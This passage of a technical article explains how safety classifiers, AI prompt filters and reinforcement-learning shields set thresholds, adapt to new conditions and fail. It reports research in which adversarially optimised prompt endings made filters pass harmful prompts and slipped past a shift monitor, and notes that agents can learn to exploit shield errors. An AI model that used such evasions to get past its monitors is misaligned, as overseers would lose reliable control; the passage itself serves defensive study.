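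The second assumption depends on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. Weights of 99 and 1 have the same ratio as 0.99 and 0.01, but they make the factor in the formula 100 times larger, so it never falls below 1. Gans acknowledges that the assumption can fail whenever a weight exceeds 1, and that weighting could then make the model learn more. Autor and colleagues had already argued that enlarging all the weights would not help, because engineers would normally offset the change by making each training step smaller. Their experiments scaled the weights so that a model using only the base rates would have the same expected loss in both versions.

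Most safety classifiers sort cases into only two classes, where the measured effect is much smaller. Caplin and colleagues trained CheXNeXt 400 times at each of three weights and averaged the outputs. With errors weighted 99 to 1, the models trained with those weights had a loss of 0.01370. The models trained with weights of 7 to 3 had a loss of 0.01365 after conversion, which is about 0.4% lower. A test across all three weights showed that the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance, but an improvement this small would rarely change a decision.

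This agrees with earlier work that Autor and colleagues cite. Elkan suggested in 2001 that putting costs into training might make little difference compared with using them in the final decision. Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that using the costs in the decision matters more than whether they are added during training or afterwards.

Weights are also hard to set in practice. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) shows that when a network's last layer is retrained, the effect of a weight depends on the ratio of features to training examples. A weight of 99 may therefore not produce the right decisions for a cost ratio of 99.

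### When weighting during training helps

Weighting can be better when the model is too simple to learn the true probabilities. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives an example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂. When both errors are equally bad, the best rule is to flag cases where x₁ is above zero. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag cases where x₁ is above −2.3x₂. The two boundaries are straight lines with different slopes.

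A simple linear model trained with an unweighted loss learns a score based on x₁ alone. Lowering its threshold moves the boundary sideways but cannot tilt it, so the model makes unnecessary errors at every threshold. The same kind of model can find the tilted line if its training loss is suitably weighted. A more flexible model could learn the true probabilities and would not need the weighting.

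Finocchiaro and colleagues also found this advantage on public datasets from the UCI repository, particularly with very simple models. They do not recommend weighted losses in general, and note that a model trained without weights can serve many users with different costs. Their result matters most where a classifier has to be small, perhaps because it runs on a cheap sensor or regulators want to inspect its rules.

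Some classifiers, such as the support vector machine that Quindlen and colleagues used, output a boundary without probabilities. A support vector machine usually trains on the hinge loss, which penalises cases that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss gives the best decision for each case but not the probability of danger. The designer can shift the boundary afterwards, but the formula for the threshold does not apply, because a case's distance from the boundary is not a probability. Weighting the hinge loss by the cost of each type of error builds those costs into the boundary during training.

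Weights can also reflect that some misses are worse than others. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each training example a weight of 1 + λc, where c is the cost of the failure and λ controls its influence. A robot's designers may know how much damage past failures did, but this information isn't available for a failure that hasn't happened yet. Weighting lets the classifier learn which situations tend to lead to severe failures. A single threshold on the probability of failure would treat a scratched wheel and an injured bystander alike. The designers could also estimate severity separately with a second model and multiply its output by the probability of failure.

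Training with costs for individual examples has mostly given disappointing results in experiments. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compared ordinary cross-entropy with several training methods that use these costs. None of the methods consistently reduced costs on the real datasets, although they clearly helped on an artificial one. Fine-tuning the underlying model reduced costs much more than any cost-based training method did with that model fixed.

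The same paper tested focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently. This focuses training on difficult cases, which are not necessarily the most harmful, so focal loss is no substitute for a threshold based on costs.

Another argument for weighting is that people who use a classifier's output may not apply a 1% threshold correctly, if they apply it at all. Gans describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received probabilities from an AI system. The radiologists knew the probabilities were well calibrated, but many overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements.

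In Gans's model, an output that contains more information takes more attention to use. Weighted training produces a less informative output that takes less attention. It is the better choice if the attention saved is worth more than the information lost, or if users would otherwise ignore the tool.

But this argument assumes that users have to use the output as it is. Gans points out that a designer could train without weights and then show a simple recommendation, such as "urgent" or "not urgent". That seems better in most cases, since it requires little attention from users and loses nothing in training. A fully automatic filter doesn't have this problem, because software applies the threshold.

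### Setting a maximum miss rate

Neyman–Pearson classification minimizes false alarms for operators with a fixed limit on misses. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which rule is best for this kind of problem. The rule divides how common a piece of evidence is among dangerous cases by how common it is among safe ones, and flags the cases where that ratio is highest. The ratio rises with the probability of danger, so a classifier that ranks cases by their true probability of danger is ideal.

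In practice, the operator has to estimate the miss rate from a limited number of examples. One standard procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum miss rate, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it through bad luck, such as 5%.
2. Train a classifier in any way that produces a score.
3. Score a set of dangerous examples that played no part in the training, and sort them from the lowest score to the highest.
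4. Work out how many of the lowest-scoring examples the system can afford to miss. The number m is acceptable if a classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss m or fewer of the examples no more than 5% of the time.
5. Take the largest acceptable m and put the threshold at the next score above those m examples.

With 300 dangerous examples, the operator can allow at most 8 misses, or 2.7%, to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is within a 5% limit. If the operator allowed 15 misses, which is exactly 5%, the true miss rate would exceed the limit about half the time. A 5% limit requires at least 59 examples, and with 59 the threshold has to catch all of them. A 1% limit requires at least 299.

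The procedure assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same population as the dangerous cases the system will encounter. It does not require calibrated probabilities, a cost ratio or a base rate. It places no limit on false alarms, so a poor classifier may have to flag nearly everything to meet the target.

Conformal risk control is a newer method that limits an average loss, which can include partial failures as well as complete misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, set out the procedure:

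1. Choose a limit, α, and a loss that has a maximum value, B, and never rises as the system becomes more conservative. To limit the miss rate, count 1 for a missed dangerous case and 0 for one that the system catches, so that B is 1.
2. Set aside n examples that played no part in the training. For a miss rate, these should all be dangerous cases.
3. Calculate the average loss, R, on these examples at each threshold.
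4. Use the least conservative threshold at which (n ÷ (n + 1)) × R + B ÷ (n + 1) is no more than α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The term B ÷ (n + 1) accounts for the next case by assuming it will have the worst possible loss. The proof treats the n examples and the next case as a single group in which any member was equally likely to come last. If the group's average loss is at most α, the expected loss of the last member is therefore at most α too.

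This reasoning requires the cases to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution regardless of their order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but the guarantee can fail if the population later changes. The most conservative setting must also meet the limit, which it always does when the limit is on misses, because that setting flags every case.

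The two procedures allow different numbers of misses among the examples. The table shows how many each allows for a limit of 5%.

| Dangerous examples set aside | Misses allowed, Neyman–Pearson with 95% confidence | Misses allowed, conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Too few examples | 0 |
| 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 300 | 8 | 14 |

Conformal risk control is more lenient because it guarantees only the average miss rate. If many operators each drew 300 examples and used this method, their average miss rate would be just under 5%, but about 46% of them would have a true miss rate above 5%. With the Neyman–Pearson procedure, at most 5% would. A hospital that sets one threshold and keeps it for years has good reason to want the stricter guarantee, while a company that recalibrates hundreds of filters may care more about the average.

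Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on a model that outlines polyps (growths in the gut) in medical images. They aimed to miss an average of at most 10% of each polyp's area. They set the threshold on 1,000 images and checked it on 781, repeating this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In a similar test on photographs of everyday objects, the system missed an average of 9.96% of the objects.

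These averages can hide serious failures. A system that found nine polyps completely and missed the tenth altogether would also meet a 10% limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to limit the average loss among the worst outcomes, which suits cases where a few large failures matter more than many small ones.

To limit the miss rate, operators also have to average over dangerous cases only. If the n examples include safe cases, the method instead limits missed dangers as a share of all cases. When 1% of cases are dangerous, a filter that flags nothing would meet a 5% limit, because its misses would be only 1% of all cases.

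The method cannot directly limit total expected harm either. As a system becomes more conservative, harm from misses falls but harm from false alarms rises, so the total may fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail by almost any amount when the loss can change direction like this. An operator can instead limit misses and then compare classifiers by how many false alarms each produces while staying within that limit.

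*Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) applies the method to radiotherapy. Before treatment, a plan should score at least 95% on a test of whether the machine delivers the intended dose. A model predicts a range for this score. A prediction is a miss if the whole range lies above 95% but the true score is below 95%, since staff might then approve a faulty plan. Conformal risk control makes the ranges wide enough to keep such misses within a chosen limit.

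Later papers try to meet the same limits with fewer false alarms or less caution. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the original procedure can leave part of the permitted risk unused, and gives a way to use it. *Conformal Risk Training* builds the limit into training and reports significantly better performance than applying it only afterwards. This is evidence against always ignoring the system's eventual purpose during training, though the guarantee still depends on exchangeable cases and a loss that moves in one direction.

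### Acting when the cost ratio is unknown or disputed

An operator who is unsure of the cost ratio can use an average. Suppose a miss could be 50 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and both seem equally likely. Expected harm rises in proportion to the cost of a miss, so the operator should act as if the ratio were 125, which gives a threshold of 0.8%. This works if only the cost of a miss is uncertain. Even a small chance of a catastrophe can raise the average enormously, so the operator should check how much the result depends on the most extreme estimate.

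Averaging does not settle a dispute between people with different values or interests, such as a hospital and its patients. But they may disagree about fewer cases than they expect. Someone who believes the ratio is 50 would flag every case with a risk above 2%, and someone who believes it is 200 would flag every case above 0.5%, so they disagree only about cases between 0.5% and 2%. The operator can count those cases and perhaps give them a milder fallback, such as a quick human review instead of a block.

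People can also agree on a classifier without agreeing on a threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* describes a long tradition, starting with Thompson and Brier, of plotting the value of a prediction across a range of thresholds. If one classifier does less harm throughout the disputed range, everyone should prefer it. In the earlier example of crossing ROC curves, the old classifier was better whenever a miss was more than about 59 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who puts the ratio at 70 and someone who puts it at 200 would therefore both choose the old classifier.

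Gans considers disputed or changing costs a strong reason to train without weights. Several operators can then use the same classifier with different thresholds, and a policy change requires no retraining. This flexibility is valuable even if weighted training would be slightly better for one particular cost ratio.

A maximum miss rate implies a ratio of false alarms accepted per miss prevented, even if the operator never states one. If a calibrated classifier has to flag every case with a risk above 0.1% to stay within the limit, the operator is accepting up to 999 false alarms to prevent one more miss. If the limit allows a threshold of 20%, the operator is accepting at most four. Calculating this ratio gives people who disagree about the limit something concrete to discuss, and may show that they need a better classifier to meet any reasonable limit without too many false alarms.

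## Adapting a classifier to new conditions

A limit on a classifier's miss rate is of little use if the cases it handles after deployment differ from the examples used to set its threshold. This can happen when a hospital adopts a triage tool built with data from another hospital's patients, when a company launches a chatbot filter in a new country, or when a robot trained in simulation is used in a real warehouse.

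Domain adaptation means adjusting a classifier trained in a source domain, where labelled examples are plentiful, to do the same task in a target domain, where there are few or none. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the example of a spam filter trained on someone's work email and then used on their home computer. It may treat many personal messages as spam because its training data contained nothing like them. In this case the change of domain causes false alarms, but other changes cause misses, and the standard theory does not distinguish between the two.

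### A bound on errors in the new domain

Much of the theory builds on a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Apart from an allowance for the limited number of examples, it is:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + error of the best joint classifier

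The source error is the share of source cases that the classifier gets wrong. Labelled source examples are enough to estimate it.

Two classifiers of the kind under consideration may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. The distance between the domains is the largest such gap for any pair. If one pair disagrees on 2% of source cases and 9% of target cases, the distance is at least 7 percentage points. Estimating the distance requires only an unlabeled sample of cases from each domain.

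The last term is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier can achieve. If this sum is large, no classifier performs well in both domains. Estimating it requires labelled target cases, which the operator usually lacks. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues list contain a similar term that cannot be estimated.

The proof has three steps:

1. When the classifier is wrong about a target case, either the best joint classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error is therefore at most the joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target domain.
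2. That rate of disagreement is higher than the one in the source domain by no more than the distance.
3. In the source domain, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

A miss and a false alarm each count as one error in every quantity in the proof. The bound can therefore tighten while the miss rate grows, as in this invented example, where 2% of target cases are dangerous.

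| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 4% | 2% |
| Distance between the domains | 6% | 1% |
| Error of the best joint classifier | 2% | 2% |
| Bound on target error | 12% | 5% |
| Actual target error | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Target false-alarm rate | 8% | 1% |
| Target miss rate | 10% | 70% |

The bound does limit misses indirectly, because the miss rate cannot exceed the target error divided by the base rate. But when 2% of cases are dangerous, the classifier could miss all of them and still meet a 5% bound. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, the bound would have to be 0.1% or lower.

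### How alignment can turn dangers into misses

Many adaptation methods are designed to shrink the first two terms of the bound together. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known design, the domain-adversarial network. In this network, an encoder turns each case into a list of numbers, and a label classifier learns to sort the encoded source cases into dangerous and safe. A domain classifier learns to predict whether an encoded case came from the source or the target, while the encoder learns to make that prediction harder. If training succeeds completely, the encoded source cases and encoded target cases look identical as groups.

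Suppose 10% of source cases and 30% of target cases are dangerous, and the label classifier makes no errors on the source. It then flags 10% of source cases, and it also flags 10% of target cases because the encoded target cases have the same distribution as the encoded source cases. Out of 1,000 target cases, 300 are dangerous and the classifier flags 100. Even if every flag is correct, it misses 200 of the 300 dangerous cases.

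If the shares are reversed, the classifier flags 300 of 1,000 target cases although only 100 are dangerous, so at least 200 of the flags are false alarms. The total error is at least 20% either way. Wu and colleagues prove that whenever alignment is perfect and source error is zero, the target error is at least as large as the gap between the two shares.

For safety, the direction of the change matters more than the size of the gap. When danger is more common in the target domain, a perfectly aligned classifier that makes no source errors has a miss rate of at least

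1 − (dangerous share in the source ÷ dangerous share in the target)

If the share of dangerous cases rises from 0.5% to 1%, the classifier misses at least half of them. Its accuracy could still be 99.5%, so a team that watched only accuracy would probably be satisfied.

This result only partly applies to a deliberately conservative classifier. If the classifier flagged 30% of source cases, many of them false alarms, it would also flag 30% of target cases, which is enough to include every dangerous one. But the alignment doesn't ensure that the dangerous cases would be among those flagged.

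Zhao and colleagues give an example in which alignment fails even though dangerous cases make up the same share of both domains. Source cases are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are dangerous. Target cases are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are dangerous. The rule "flag anything between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to every source case and subtracts 1 from every target case makes the two groups match exactly, since both now run from 0 to 1. But the dangerous half is now the upper one in the source and the lower one in the target, so a classifier that is perfect on the encoded source cases gets every target case wrong.

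The first two terms of the bound are zero after this encoding, but the third has risen from 0 to 1. An operator without target labels would see the improvement but not the rise in the third term.

For cases where the shares differ, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower limit on the two errors combined:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (distance between the class shares − distance between the encoded domains)²

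The bound applies when the distance between the two domains' label distributions is at least as large as the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a label applies to 10% of examples in one domain and 30% in the other, the label distance is about 0.216. If the features are perfectly aligned, the feature distance is 0, so the classifier's errors on the two domains add up to at least 2.3%.

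That figure is far below the true minimum in this example. A classifier that flags the same share of both domains must have a combined error of at least 20%, because that share cannot be both 10% and 30%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is not always the tightest possible. In the example with equal shares, the limit is zero although the combined error is 100%.

The limit shows that close alignment makes some error unavoidable when class shares differ, whatever the learning method. It does not determine how much of that error consists of misses, or in which domain the misses fall. Swapping the 10% and 30% shares leaves the limit at 2.3%, but the unavoidable target errors of a classifier that is perfect on the source change from misses to false alarms.

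Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to recognise handwritten digits and house numbers from three collections with different shares of each digit. In four transfers between collections, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten rounds of training and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept rising. The experiment measured only overall accuracy, so it does not show which digits the networks began to confuse. The results suggest that source accuracy is a poor guide to when training should stop.

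### Treating dangerous cases separately

One repair to the theory is to consider dangerous cases alone:

target miss rate ≤ source miss rate + distance between the dangerous cases in the two domains

Here the distance is the largest difference, across the classifiers under consideration, between the shares of dangerous cases that a classifier passes in the two domains. The inequality follows from that definition. It has no term for a joint classifier and doesn't depend on the base rate. But measuring the distance requires known dangerous cases from the target domain, and an operator who has those could measure the miss rate itself. The inequality is more useful as a guide to design, because it shows that adaptation should bring the dangerous cases in the two domains closer together, not just make the domains look alike overall.

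Some class-by-class bounds lose this advantage by adding the classes together again. In *Addressing Domain Shift via Imbalance-Aware Domain Adaptation in Embryo Development Assessment*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure a separate distance for each class, but multiply it by the class's share in whichever domain has less of it. If 1% of cases are dangerous in both domains, the dangerous cases could change completely and add only one percentage point to the bound. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that rare classes have less influence.

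The training method in the same paper does more for rare classes than the paper's bound does. It weights each source class in inverse proportion to its share, so with two classes the alignment treats the source as evenly split. That helps when the target is also close to an even split. In the paper's data, embryos at the blastocyst stage, about five or six days after fertilisation, make up 28.9% of images from clinical time-lapse systems and 81.2% of those from portable microscopes. Even exact alignment with an evenly weighted source would leave a gap of 31 percentage points from the portable microscopes' share. Li and colleagues report accuracy up to 25.19% higher than existing methods, but accuracy does not measure misses separately.

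Wu and colleagues instead relax the alignment, requiring only that no type of encoded case be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. Target cases must still resemble source cases, but their proportions can differ within that limit.

The limit must be loose enough to allow for the change in class shares. In the example where danger rises from 10% to 30%, dangerous cases become three times as common, so β must be at least 2. With β at 1, the classifier could flag at most 20% of target cases, so it would miss at least a third of the dangerous ones. If danger falls from 30% to 10%, safe cases become only 1.29 times as common, and a β of 0.29 is enough. Shifts that risk causing misses therefore need a much looser limit than shifts that risk causing false alarms.

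Relaxing the limit allows any errors the classifier makes on the source to become more common in the target, and the bound grows by up to β times the source error. Choosing β well also requires some idea of how common danger is in the target, which is hard to get without labels. Wu and colleagues found that their method improved target performance when class shares changed and did about as well as standard alignment when they did not. They leave open how to guarantee that training finds a good alignment, since a bad one can satisfy the same limit.

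### Limits on misses that carry over

The miss limit in Neyman–Pearson classification does not depend on the base rate. A threshold that misses 5% of dangerous cases will still miss 5% when danger becomes three times as common, as long as the dangerous cases look the same as before. Scott (2018) calls this property immunity in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*.

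*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) extends the idea to classifiers that can leave cases undecided. The user sets a limit for each type of error and an acceptable chance of exceeding either limit. The method uses labelled examples of both classes to set its cut-offs, and the guarantee holds however the proportions of the two classes change. If one class has no labelled examples, the method leaves every case undecided.

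Scott is mainly interested in a harder situation, where the probability of danger attached to a given case may also change. His criterion limits the share of target cases that the classifier flags, then catches as many dangers as possible within that limit. It suits an operator whose reviewers can check only 2% of requests. The procedure is simple:

1. Train a classifier on labelled source cases.
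2. Use it to rank unlabelled cases from the target domain by risk.
3. Flag the top 2%.

Scott proves that this is optimal, with enough data, under two conditions. First, a case that is riskier than another in the source must also be riskier in the target, though the probabilities themselves can all change. Second, the source must contain every kind of case that appears in the target. A new style of attack that looks harmless to the old classifier would violate the first condition and perhaps both.

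The criterion has a serious limitation for safety because it fixes the number of flags and lets the miss rate vary. If dangerous requests rise from 1% to 5% of the total and reviewers still check only 2%, the system misses at least 60% of the dangerous ones, even with a perfect ranking. Limiting the miss rate instead would avoid this, but setting the threshold would require labelled dangerous requests from the new conditions.

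Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, study how to get the most from a small number of such labels when both classes have changed. A classifier that meets its miss limit in the source may then break it in the target. Relying on the target examples alone is also risky, because a classifier can meet the limit on a few examples by luck. For a safety classifier, their method would work roughly as follows:

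1. Use the labelled target examples to draw up a shortlist of classifiers that appear to meet the miss limit and have close to the lowest possible false-alarm rate.
2. Find the strictest limit on source misses that at least one classifier on the shortlist can meet, and drop the classifiers that exceed it.
3. Among those left, choose one that has few false alarms in both domains. If there is none, choose using the target examples alone.

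The source data help eliminate classifiers that passed the target test by luck. Kalan and colleagues prove that the method lowers both error rates when the source data are informative, and otherwise does as well as using the target examples alone. The miss rate may still exceed the limit by a small margin, which halves when the number of dangerous target examples quadruples.

It is hard to predict how useful a source task will be. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025) cites earlier research showing that source and target tasks that seem unrelated in ordinary classification can still be useful for each other in outlier detection.

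### Detecting a shift after deployment

These methods assume that the operator knows the conditions have changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm without labels. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores and that of a stored set of earlier scores. Leong applied it to four classifiers of harmful prompts: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and two smaller models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation.

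Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as reworded harmful prompts or known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). In 694 of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a comparison stream with no change. With the shorter window, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the change. In the other 106 runs, the monitor raised an alarm too early or on the comparison stream.

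This was an easy test, because the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where harmful prompts were mixed into normal traffic at a steady rate, the monitor detected them 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of the traffic.

The monitor also tends to miss the errors that matter most. Leong took 22 harmful prompts whose endings had been optimised to make DeBERTa label them safe, and ran them through all four classifiers. DeBERTa's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. A prompt that fools the classifier gets a low score, so it looks like ordinary safe traffic.

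The alarm threshold also needs to suit the traffic the monitor receives. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%.

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt using conformal prediction, a method related to conformal risk control. It gives each prompt a set of plausible labels that is meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, and it abstains if the set contains both labels or neither. To account for the shift, it gives more weight to stored examples that resemble the new traffic. It estimates the resemblance by training a simple model to distinguish old prompts from new ones.

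The weighting failed for three of the four classifiers. Each prompt's internal representation has 768 to 4,096 numbers, which gave the simple model enough detail to separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It scored every stored example as unlike the new traffic, so they all received the minimum weight. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, apart from a small change caused by the formula. The system gave no warning, and the effective sample size, a common diagnostic, was at its maximum of 300, which is normally a good sign.

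All the new prompts in this test were harmful, so the share of sets containing the right label is also the share of harmful prompts whose sets included "harmful" as a possible label. For reworded prompts, this share rose from about 18% before the weighting to 19% after it with Llama Guard, and from about 40% to 79% with DeBERTa, the one classifier that avoided the collapse.

Compressing each representation to 32 numbers fixed the problem in the cases Leong tested. On jailbreak prompts, the share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 64 numbers ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and at 128 both models' weights did. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so some of the recovery may have come from abstentions. All the stored examples were harmless, and a threshold set only on harmless prompts cannot guarantee a limit on missed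 harmful prompts, even if the weights are right.

### Retraining on local examples

Collecting and labelling examples from the new conditions avoids much of this guesswork. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3 to the Chinese used in Taiwan by training it further on 16,267 local prompts, about 7% of them unsafe. The original model often missed local slang, implied hatred and harmful requests phrased as gossipy questions. On 665 test prompts, 133 of them unsafe, adaptation raised recall from 56.4% to 94.0% and cut the false-alarm rate from 2.6% to 0.2%. Because both kinds of error fell, the adapted filter is safer than the original regardless of how missed unsafe prompts are weighted against false alarms.

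The comparison between different ways of adapting the model is less reassuring. Chu and colleagues also trained two versions on smaller datasets with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. One dataset included extra unsafe prompts, which another language model had written by altering safe ones. The table gives the results. Counts for the adapted versions are calculated from the published rates.

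| Version | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 14 | 56.4% | 89.2% |
| Equal shares, no extra prompts | 3 | 9 | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Equal shares, extra prompts | 5 | 5 | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Natural shares, extra prompts (TWGuard) | 8 | 1 | 94.0% | 98.6% |

Among the three adapted versions, accuracy rises as recall falls. Chu and colleagues prefer the last one because it raises the fewest false alarms, which in their experience annoy users and increase maintenance costs. Compared with the first adapted version, it misses five more unsafe prompts and raises eight fewer false alarms. If 7.18% of real prompts were unsafe, as in the training data, it would avoid about five false alarms for each extra miss, so it would do more harm than the first version if a miss were more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. However, the test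 set has so few unsafe prompts that the five extra misses could be due to chance.

Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold. Training on equal shares has the same effect as weighting the rare class more heavily, so the model flags prompts with a true risk above about 7%. A model trained on natural shares flags those above 50%. TWGuard had higher precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) at most levels of recall than the version with equal shares and extra prompts. Lowering TWGuard's threshold might therefore recover the lost recall with fewer false alarms. But TWGuard also had about seven times as much training data as that version, so the shares may not explain why it ranks prompts better.

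A search found no direct experiment in which a safety monitor adapted to a new domain became more accurate there but less sensitive than the unadapted version. TWGuard shows that pattern only between adapted versions. The nearest other evidence is *MASH-Bench*, in which Sharma and Sharma (2026) classified past mass shootings by severity using four databases. Each model learned from three databases and predicted the most severe category in the fourth.

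Two standard adaptation methods made the models much less sensitive. One aligned the statistics of the databases, and the other gave more weight to training cases that resembled the new ones. Recall of the most severe category fell by 33 to 68 percentage points on three databases and stayed at zero on the fourth, which lacked five of the features the models relied on. The size of these falls is uncertain because the paper's tables give different starting recalls for what should be the same models. The paper also reports no accuracy figures for the adapted models, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose as recall fell.

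A domain-adversarial network raised recall on the fourth database from zero to an average of 28%. But it achieved high recall only by flagging most of the 6,162 incidents, and about 0.2% of its flags were correct.

Sharma and Sharma also tested a correction for known changes in class shares. It multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of its target share to its source share, then rescales the results to add up to one. Recall fell on all three databases with usable features, from 34% to 25% on one and from 56% to 17% on another. Precision rose on two of them.

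Correcting a classifier's probabilities for a new base rate can lead to wrong decisions even when the corrected probabilities are right. Suppose a classifier learns from data in which half the cases are dangerous, then moves to a domain where 2% are. An output of 80% becomes a corrected probability of about 7.5%. A system that picks the likelier label would have flagged this case before the correction but now passes it. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any case above 1%, including this one. An operator who corrects for a lower base rate therefore has to replace the 50% threshold with one based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms, or the correction will increase misses.

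## Shields in reinforcement learning

The adaptation bound in the previous section compares two fixed sets of cases, but the cases a shield handles change as the agent learns and adjusts its behaviour to what the shield lets through. People who rely on an alarm may also adapt to it, but training makes the adaptation systematic. The agent can learn to trigger a shield error every time, even if that error is rare in a test set.

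### How a shield works

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. By repeating this many times, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. A shield is a safety classifier for pairs of a state and an action.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place the shield either before the agent, where it limits the agent to safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a shield before the agent needs a learning algorithm that can work with a restricted list of actions. A shield after the agent works with any algorithm but can distort learning, because the agent may attribute the replacement action's results to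 its own choice.

In either position, the shield has to act well before any harm occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Blocking the accelerator at the edge is useless if the car needs 50 metres to stop. The shield has to block every action after which nothing the car does can prevent the fall.

To work out in advance which actions could make an accident unavoidable, designers need a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues use a simplified model that allows for everything the real environment might do. If the model covers everything, the shield blocks every such action. It may also block safe actions, because the model can include events that never happen.

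When nobody can write such a model down, designers can train a shield on data. A common choice is a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how much harm will follow an action or how likely the agent is to stay safe. A critic can block safe actions or miss unsafe ones, and there is usually no proven limit on its misses. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that learns only part of its model from data. Designers are assumed to know which events can follow each action but not how likely they are, and those probabilities are estimated from the agent's experience.

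A shield based on a known model also fails if the model is wrong. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, tested a critic that used a simulator's standard physics to predict a four-legged robot's next state. They then put the simulated robot on uneven ground and pushed it harder than in training. At one point the predicted safety score fell to about 0.5 while the actual score stayed close to 1, and the shield made unnecessary corrections. The same mismatch could make the shield miss an imminent fall.

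### Setting the risk limit

Where chance plays a part, every action may carry some risk, and a shield that tolerated none might block everything. Probabilistic shields therefore have a risk tolerance, δ. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield allows the action if

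risk of the action ≤ δ

With δ at 1%, the shield allows actions with risks of 0.2% and 0.8% and blocks one with a risk of 3%. If every action's risk exceeds δ, the shield allows only the least risky action.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

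δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

A higher δ makes this shield stricter. At δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions at most twice as risky as the safest one, so only the 0.2% action passes. In a more dangerous state, where the three risks are 4%, 5% and 20%, the same setting allows the first two. All three exceed the 1% cap, which would leave only the 4% action as a last resort. When one action has no risk, the relative rule blocks every action that carries any risk, for any δ above zero.

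A 1% cap corresponds to a cost ratio of 99, as with any other classifier, but a shield applies its cap at every step. If an agent takes an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The shield can permit every one of those actions because it calculates each action's risk as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. An agent pursuing reward may take the next permitted risk instead. Keeping the total risk to 1% over 100 such steps would require a cap δ of about 0.01%.

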